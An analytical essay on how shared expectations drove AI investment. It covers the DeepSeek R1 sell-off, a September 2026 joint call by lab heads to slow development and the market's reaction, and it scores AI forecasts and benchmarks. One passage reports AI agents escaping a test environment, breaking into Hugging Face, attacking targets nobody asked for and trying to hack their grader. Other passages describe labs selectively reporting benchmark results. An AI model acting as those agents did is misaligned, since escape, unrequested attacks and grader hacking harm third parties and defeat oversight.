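Spending records show that the hyperscalers moved at the same time and that they, their lenders and their suppliers are all exposed to the same disappointment, but not why any of them moved. Microsoft's cut in October doesn't help identify motives either, because rivals can't learn anything about demand from a late delivery. A sharp, unexplained budget cut by one of the four would be better evidence, because companies that had been copying it would reconsider, while a rival might build faster to take its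 customers.

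## Two shocks to shared expectations

Sudden news can reveal more about shared expectations than years of rising budgets, because many people learn the same thing at once and researchers can compare their reactions. Economists call such an event a natural experiment if it resembles a test they might have designed. Two events in the AI boom may qualify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made advanced AI look much cheaper to build. On 12 September 2026 the heads of four competing labs publicly agreed, within nine hours, that AI should advance more slowly. Chip shares fell sharply after each event, but the hyperscalers kept spending.

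### DeepSeek's R1

R1 works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a description of its training. R1 scored close to the best American models of the time on tests and seemed to need far less computing. If labs could do the same work with fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer than investors had assumed. But R1 had been public for days before investors sold Nvidia and other AI suppliers all at once, so the technical news alone cannot explain the timing.

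Part of the delay was probably the time it takes to understand a technical paper, since few fund managers can judge a training method without help. That delay would explain a gradual fall, as one fund after another reached its conclusion, better than a sudden one.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's model explains why the sell-off was so sudden. In the model, a widely noticed event lets investors who already doubt a price sell at the same time. An investor who read DeepSeek's paper on the day it came out would have learned little more about R1 by the day of the sell-off, except that everyone else now knew about it too.

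Some sellers may also have mistaken other sellers for experts, an easy error when R1's effect on chip sales was so unclear. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each answer by 90%. The industry then needs a tenth as many chips if customers ask the same number of questions, but twice as many if lower prices lead them to ask 20 times as many questions. Investors couldn't learn from DeepSeek's paper which would happen, so other people's trades may have looked like the best evidence they had.

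Nvidia's shares later recovered, as one would expect if the sellers had no special information. But good news about demand for AI also arrived in the meantime, so the recovery does not show that the lower price was a mistake.

The hyperscalers' response is a little more informative. Alphabet more than doubled its capital expenditure between 2024 and the year to June 2026. A rational cascade breaks easily, and R1 was public news that could have made boards reconsider, so their decision to keep building is some evidence against a cascade among them. But R1 gave a board no reason to cut spending if the board expected cheaper AI to attract more customers, or if it was worried about rivals and now had one more.

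### The call of 12 September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on his website at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. He argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under his proposal, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

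His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but did not commit to slowing down on its own.

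Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), replied "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

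In June, Anthropic had already said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported. Its model Claude was by then writing 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic feared that AI might soon design its own successors. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research.

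Two other events made the question more urgent. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

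### The market's reaction

Shares of companies that supply AI hardware fell steeply when stock markets opened on Monday 14 September. The table combines closing figures from *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (金融界, 2026) and *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026).

| Share or index | What it represents | Change |
|---|---|---|
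| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 30 chip companies | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Arm | Chip designs | −9.7% |
| Corning | Optical fibre and glass | −13.7% |
| SoftBank | A large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +13.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +13.1% |

Shares of all 30 companies in the chip index fell, and the index had its worst day since 1 July. According to media reports cited by 金融界, the chip industry and its suppliers lost more than $500 billion in market value.

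There was plenty of other bad news. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5%, its highest level since October 2023. Oil rose above $100 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 92%. Bank of America also gave investors bad news about its earnings.

These events probably explain only a small part of the fall in chip shares. The chip index fell by 5.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500. Chip shares usually swing more than the market, but even if they always moved three times as much, the market's fall would account for only about 1.4 points. Falling chip shares also caused some of the market's fall, so even this estimate probably overstates the effect of these events.

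The hyperscalers are a better comparison because higher interest rates and oil prices should have hurt them too. Yet Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell. Investors were apparently starting to distinguish companies that depend on continued capital expenditure from those that could profit by cutting it. Amazon was an exception, slipping slightly during the day, according to Sunil (2026) in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*.

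The theory of contests predicts this pattern. If the four firms competing for a $100 billion prize in the earlier example all halved their spending, each would be as likely to win as before, and its average gain would rise from $6.25 billion to about $15.6 billion. Their suppliers would lose half their sales. Investors who bought hyperscalers and sold chipmakers were betting on something like this, which suggests they saw some of the spending as a cost of rivalry rather than a good investment in its own right.

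The number of labs that spoke also matters. Anthropic had published its worries about speed in June, so much of the essay's argument was already public. But a chipmaker has little to fear if one lab slows down alone, since that lab's rivals may buy the chips it no longer wants. A joint slowdown would reduce total demand. The endorsements therefore gave chip investors evidence that a joint slowdown was possible, which the essay alone could not, even if they contained no new facts about AI.

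Markets were closed all weekend, so it is impossible to measure how much each endorsement added to the essay's effect. On a trading day, Nvidia's share price after each reply would have given a rough estimate. Monday's opening prices instead reflected everything since Friday, including an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That may have contributed as much to SoftBank's fall as any slowdown, because a public offering would have made it easier for SoftBank to sell its stake in OpenAI.

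#### Spending plans afterwards

Chip investors seem to have expected lower capital expenditure, and the hyperscalers' October results are the first chance to check whether they were right. At the midpoint of each range, the four companies' combined plan for 2026 fell from about $732.5 billion before the call to $730 billion after it, or about a third of 1%. Microsoft's late deliveries more than account for the drop.

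On the day of the sell-off, the investment research firm Bernstein argued that slower development need not mean less spending on computing. Budgets so far support that view, but companies order chips and power far in advance, so six weeks is a short time to judge by and next year's spending will be a better test.

Unchanged budgets don't show that the labs ignored their own call, either. A lab that trains models more slowly can use the same chips to serve customers or run safety tests. Capital expenditure is therefore a good way to check whether chip investors' fears came true, but a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing.

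Funding for the labs themselves continued. By the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public offering described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that the technology could pose catastrophic risks. If the call lowered expected payoffs for the labs, it did not lower them enough to stop either company from seeking a very high valuation.

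### From Trump's refusal to the Accord

President Donald Trump at first rejected the idea of a slowdown. On the Sunday after the essay, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen. He said America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, he wrote that AI needed no control or guardrail except a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel.

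On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies that train or deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risk that they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

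The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord mentions that these measures might one day become law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not address speed.

Trump had thus accepted something close to the first step of Amodei's plan but left out the slowdown. Nvidia's signature suggests that the Accord requires little slowing of development, since a real limit could cost the company a lot of money. Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

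By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Two months after four labs had endorsed a slower pace, a limit binding on all of them was still only a proposal.

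### Why the labs agreed

The four executives spoke one after another, and each could see the earlier statements, much like people in an information cascade. Hassabis had seen three well-informed rivals take the same side before he replied. In the standard model, observers would learn nothing about his private view from his agreement.

Altman's case fits less well, because his own information seems to have already supported the same conclusion. In an interview on Friday, the day before the essay appeared, he said OpenAI was staying private because it had too much safety work to do. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes his post from Saturday, in which he wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". He might have known that the essay was coming, but his remark in July makes it unlikely that he changed his mind that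 morning.

Musk is more likely to have been a follower. Berkowitz says Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he did sign a 2023 open letter asking for a pause. He replied to the 3,800-word essay within about an hour, which is enough time to read it but hardly enough to work out what a slower pace would mean for his company.

Reputation could also have played a part. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and some members of Congress wanted to act on AI immediately. An executive who kept quiet while his rivals endorsed caution risked looking reckless, whatever he believed. This pressure would have grown with each endorsement, so it might explain Hassabis's reply better than Altman's, but Hassabis's post doesn't show whether it influenced him.

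#### The same incidents

The labs had also seen much the same evidence. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his view. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of AI agents could do. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

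Other labs, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but milder incidents. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Several labs could have changed their minds for this reason without paying attention to one another.

Common evidence explains the labs' agreement better than it explains why they all agreed on the same Saturday. The Hugging Face incident was nearly two months old. Coxon's resignation was more recent, but the heads of the labs learned little from it about their own models. As with R1, people had the information for some time but acted on it together only after a very public event.

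#### Nobody wanted to go first

The timing makes more sense if several labs already wanted to slow down but none would do so alone. The employees described this problem in their July statement, writing that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Once Amodei had spoken, the others could agree without being the first to look weak.

This resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm does what it expects its rival to do. In that range, a public statement that rivals believe could be enough to slow them all. The way Amodei divided his plan also fits this reading. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops, which a lab can provide alone without falling far behind. Amodei left the limits on speed for labs to adopt together, since a lab that adopted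 them alone could lose its lead.

A lab with no wish to slow down could have said the same things. A lab that offers to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything as long as the others carry on. The statements were also easier to make because nobody had defined "slow". Altman later added that pacing did not mean stopping, and Amodei himself wrote that progress would still seem fast. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their call was just an attempt to get rules that suited them.

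No joint slowdown had followed by November. OpenAI paused some of its training later in September, but because of its own security failure. The lack of a joint slowdown could mean that the endorsements were empty, or that a few posts were too weak a promise for rivals to rely on. It could also mean that the four labs were not the only ones that mattered. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed, or those projects would overtake them. China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed his essay as a Cold War playbook.

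On the public evidence, the incidents probably gave the labs a shared reason for concern, and the essay gave them a safe opportunity to express it. Musk may have been following the others. The evidence that any lab would slow down if its rivals did is much weaker, because none has yet had to do so.

#### The lawsuit

A court may have to consider the same question. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September and cite the employees' statement as a sign that the coordination began in July.

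The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to slow down but allows each to decide to do so independently. The plaintiffs therefore face a version of Manski's reflection problem, because four similar posts on one day could come from an agreement, imitation or the same bad news.

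The suit could discourage the labs from making the credible commitments that a joint slowdown would need. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate or at least enable talks between labs, while Altman said OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for an exemption. But if the case goes far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal messages from before and after the essay, which would reveal much more about who was following whom than anything the four men posted that Saturday.

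## Forecasts, surveys and benchmark scores compared with results

Manski recommended asking people what they expect instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Several groups have asked researchers and forecasters for dated, numerical predictions about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to check whether expectations about capabilities were too high. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low. The clearest exceptions came from people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years.

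### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that developed large language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with as much computing power and data as might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. 17% of respondents agreed, but the average guess was 47%, the largest gap in the survey.

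The format of the question doesn't explain the gap. Respondents chose one of five ranges, and the researchers counted each choice as the midpoint of its range, so the average guess would have been 10% if everyone had chosen the right one. Respondents mainly overrated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale and for benchmarks. They were more accurate on some other questions, such as whether a language model could in some sense understand language, where 51% agreed and the average guess was 49%. Those who felt completely confident in their guesses were the least accurate, by a small margin.

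Three quarters of the respondents followed or posted on Twitter, where a few prominent enthusiasts can easily look like a majority. A researcher who doubted scaling might have kept quiet because she thought most of her colleagues believed in it. Reputational herding could start from an imagined consensus like this, but Michael and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had changed their research because of one. Their 327 eligible respondents were about 5% of the field, and only 22% worked in industry. The people who decided how much the labs would spend on scaling may have believed in it far more than the respondents did.

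The enthusiasts may also have predicted the next few years better than the majority did. AI has since improved very quickly, but labs changed their methods as well as the size of their models, so the statement about scaling remains unproven. A researcher who mistook the enthusiasts' view for the general opinion could still have been right about the technology.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Olympiad forecast in the table comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 and later scored. The last two rows come from the institute's monthly expert panel, as reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier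 forecasting tournaments.

| Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Too low |
| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
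| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) in 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Around the end of 2024 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Late 2025 | Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| April–May 2026 | Longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

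In the 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity forecast AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave the four actual results, including the Olympiad, an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The participants didn't underestimate every new technology. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

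On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's because individual errors partly cancelled out. Averaging helps much less when most people err in the same direction, as they did about AI. An experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 had found the same bias. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on a mathematics test. The experts improved by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. These groups' beliefs about AI were correlated but too pessimistic to inflate anyone's expectations.

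Forecasters who expected more from AI did better, according to Epoch AI's figures. The figures come from an AI Digest survey of 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through posts on X and AI Digest's monthly newsletter. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the results, with Cybench the main exception. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but they were no more accurate than those who expected this later. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores do not guarantee accuracy about how soon AI will replace workers.

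#### Where the optimists were too early

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later review, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), put the pace at 70–90%. The result depends on the choice of measures and how they are averaged, but most reasonable choices show slower progress than the scenario predicted.

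A similar review of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, is less decisive. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided.

Even optimists sometimes underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, scored ten of her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By August, AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad. No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a 20% chance of happening that year. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to define, and noted that such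 tasks are also easier for AI. Any record of forecasts probably has this bias, because only questions with clear answers can be scored.

#### Experts and the labs

The more recent expert forecasts have also become outdated quickly, although the programming result was less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems at the time. Four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved five, raising the best score from 7% to 33%. The forecast of task length is more informative because the measure covers a wider range of work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures task length by how long each task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast with seven months left in the year.

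In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Planned Obsolescence reported that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen lesser-known open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software confirmed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had expected that by 2028 models would handle problems that take a person seven minutes, but GPT-6 Astra already handles ones that take about 15 to 40 minutes.

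These underestimates do not show that the labs' expectations were reasonable. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. AI could easily progress faster than the experts predicted but more slowly than the labs did. The record of *AI 2027* suggests that this may be happening, but the dates for the labs' boldest predictions have not yet arrived.

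Labs may also overestimate how much their current models help them. The mid-2026 update to *AI 2027* cites surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI sped up their programming. Their average estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters settled on a speed-up of 2 times. If he is right, a lab that trusted its staff's estimates would greatly overestimate how fast it and its rivals could automate their research.

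In Murphy and colleagues' data, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Their views later moved closer together. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. They had all seen the same nine months of progress, which could explain the change even if they didn't copy each other.

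Investors rarely publish forecasts precise enough to score. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the venture investor Nathan Benaich, is an exception. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a respectable record for specific predictions, but the totals don't show whether the failed ones were too optimistic or too cautious.

### Freelance projects and unfamiliar games

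A benchmark score is more informative if the test resembles real work and the answers are hard to memorise, as in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them.

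In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Six months later the rate was still below 5%, and HCAMag's article for human resources readers, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), reported that it had barely changed. By July it was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3%, or about 95 projects. The two next-best models in Anthropic's table had rates of about 21%.

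Chance cannot explain a jump that large, because with 230 projects, random variation would typically move a score of 41% by about three percentage points. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, since the test projects are private. Developers could still train models on similar projects, but a model that learned to do architects' drawings that way would still have that skill. Anyone who relied on the index in spring 2026 would have underestimated what AI could do by the end of the year.

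The 41.3% applies to only some kinds of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people, work whose results take months to judge, and programming that evaluators could not easily check through a website. The index therefore mostly leaves out the job of a freelancer who spends half her time working out what a client wants.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover the rules of simple games by trying things, without instructions. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to foundation results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

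That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that connects a model to a test, and it can determine, for example, how much the model remembers of its earlier moves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI could therefore advertise the highest score even though Anthropic's model did better under common conditions. Both scores are legitimate, since customers can also adapt a setup to their model, but the standard score is better for comparing labs. Even without the extra 30 points, a rise from below 1% to 70% in eight months is a very large improvement.

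### How scores get ahead of ability

Benchmark chasing can work in several ways, and the most detailed evidence comes from the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win a vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

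In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and OpenAI's had 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the rating formula, this 22-point gap implies that people preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only 53% of the time, and the best models from xAI and Google were rated between the two. With gaps this small, a slight distortion in the ratings can change the order.

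#### Testing many versions in private

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had tested many unreleased models on the Arena and did not have to publish all the results. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, which is almost the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Singh and colleagues checked the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

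LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could test privately, and that the paper's simulations exaggerated the benefit. This defence is partly convincing, because if the versions really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development, and new votes after the release should gradually remove the effect of luck. But developers with fewer versions to test have fewer chances to find one that pleases voters. Some of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the large labs on the Arena, so they had an interest in the dispute too.

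#### Reporting the best results

A lab can mislead readers by choosing which valid test results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 tests and each wins ten. If each lab publishes only its ten wins, a customer who reads one announcement will think that lab's model is clearly better. An investor who reads both may conclude that each lab has just overtaken the other.

Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version adapted for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and said that it tried out many custom versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied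 a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests.

Outsiders exposed the problem within days because they could download the model and try it. The 100-day claim about internet traffic lasted much longer, partly because few people could check it. Published scores for models that developers keep in-house are harder to check, and nervous rivals most want to know about these models.

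Some announcements include results that favor a competitor. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 includes a business test on which Google's Gemini 4 scored higher. Anthropic also warns that the labs' scores on one cybersecurity test come from different tasks, so readers can't compare them directly.

#### Training towards the test

Developers can also train a model on data that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did not improve on a general knowledge test, so it had mostly learned what scores well on the Arena. LMArena objected that a language model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain on the Arena itself.

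Forecasters know about this kind of training and can overestimate it. Some of those in the 2024 survey expected labs to work hard on SWE-bench Verified because announcements feature it so prominently, and the survey's median forecast of 88% was too high. The forecast for Cybench was too low. Many forecasters had expected labs to avoid reporting scores that might reveal dangerous hacking abilities.

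A benchmark score can therefore overstate a model's general ability and still be higher than most people predicted. Optimizing for benchmarks explains much of Llama 4's advertised rank. It explains much less of the rise in the Remote Labor Index, which uses private projects and human evaluators, and it can't explain proofs of open mathematical problems, because there were no existing answers to train on.

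### Getting it right every time

Benchmarks usually measure how often a model answers correctly, but someone who gives a model a long job also needs to know how often it will make a silly mistake. Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for answers that stayed correct across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, the average fell to 86%.

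A small error rate matters a lot in a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish only 54% of its tasks correctly. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can often notice and fix mistakes, but it shows how a model with a near-perfect test score can still disappoint an employer.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with images than with text, so the companies can't remove these errors just by using more computing power on each answer. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, so the exam probably overstates how often errors occur in ordinary use. It is better evidence that models with top scores are sometimes unreliable than of how often they are.

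This may be why expectations can be too low for mathematics and too high for everyday work. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that works, especially if a computer can check it, but someone planning a wedding can't rerun the day if the caterer doesn't turn up. Cotra likewise expected poor reliability and judgement to hold AI back most in a project like that.

### Revenue, adoption and profit

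The largest error in the 2024 survey was about revenue. Forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters a starting figure that was several months old. But many had expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and "much too bearish about AI revenue".

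*AI 2027* was closer on this point. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, slightly less than the $20 billion or so that OpenAI reached. It also predicted that investors would value that company at $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October.

Customers' results have been less impressive. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. A quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to US Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's survey from the third quarter of 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16%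 said they used it daily.

These numbers measure different things. The Census Bureau counts a café and a bank as one business each, while Gallup counts people, most of whom work for larger employers. An employee may also use AI without her company having a policy on it. McKinsey's figure covers any effect on profit, so it would stay the same if the companies that already benefit gained ten times as much. It does suggest that the benefits are not yet reaching many more companies, even as the models get much better.

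AI labs' revenue can rise while their customers' profits stay flat. Some of the revenue comes from individuals, who have no operating profit to report. Some companies pay for AI because they hope it will help later, or because their competitors have it. If AI cuts costs equally for every firm in an industry, competition may also push those firms to pass the savings on to their own customers as lower prices.

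Profits may also arrive suddenly after a long delay. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200 for a project, and that trying an AI agent first costs $10 plus $30 to check its work. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. With an automation rate of a, the average cost is

40 + (1 − a) × 200

The client saves money only if a is above 20%. In October 2025, when a was 2.5%, using AI would have raised the average cost to $235. In July 2026, at 16.1%, it would still have raised the cost to $208. At 41.3%, the cost falls to about $157, a saving of 21%. In this example, AI's ability to do the work rises more than sixfold before any client saves money, and McKinsey published its survey in August, before the largest jump. If the example is realistic, the flat 37% is a poor guide to next year. If checking costs $100 instead, AI still loses the client money at 41.3%.

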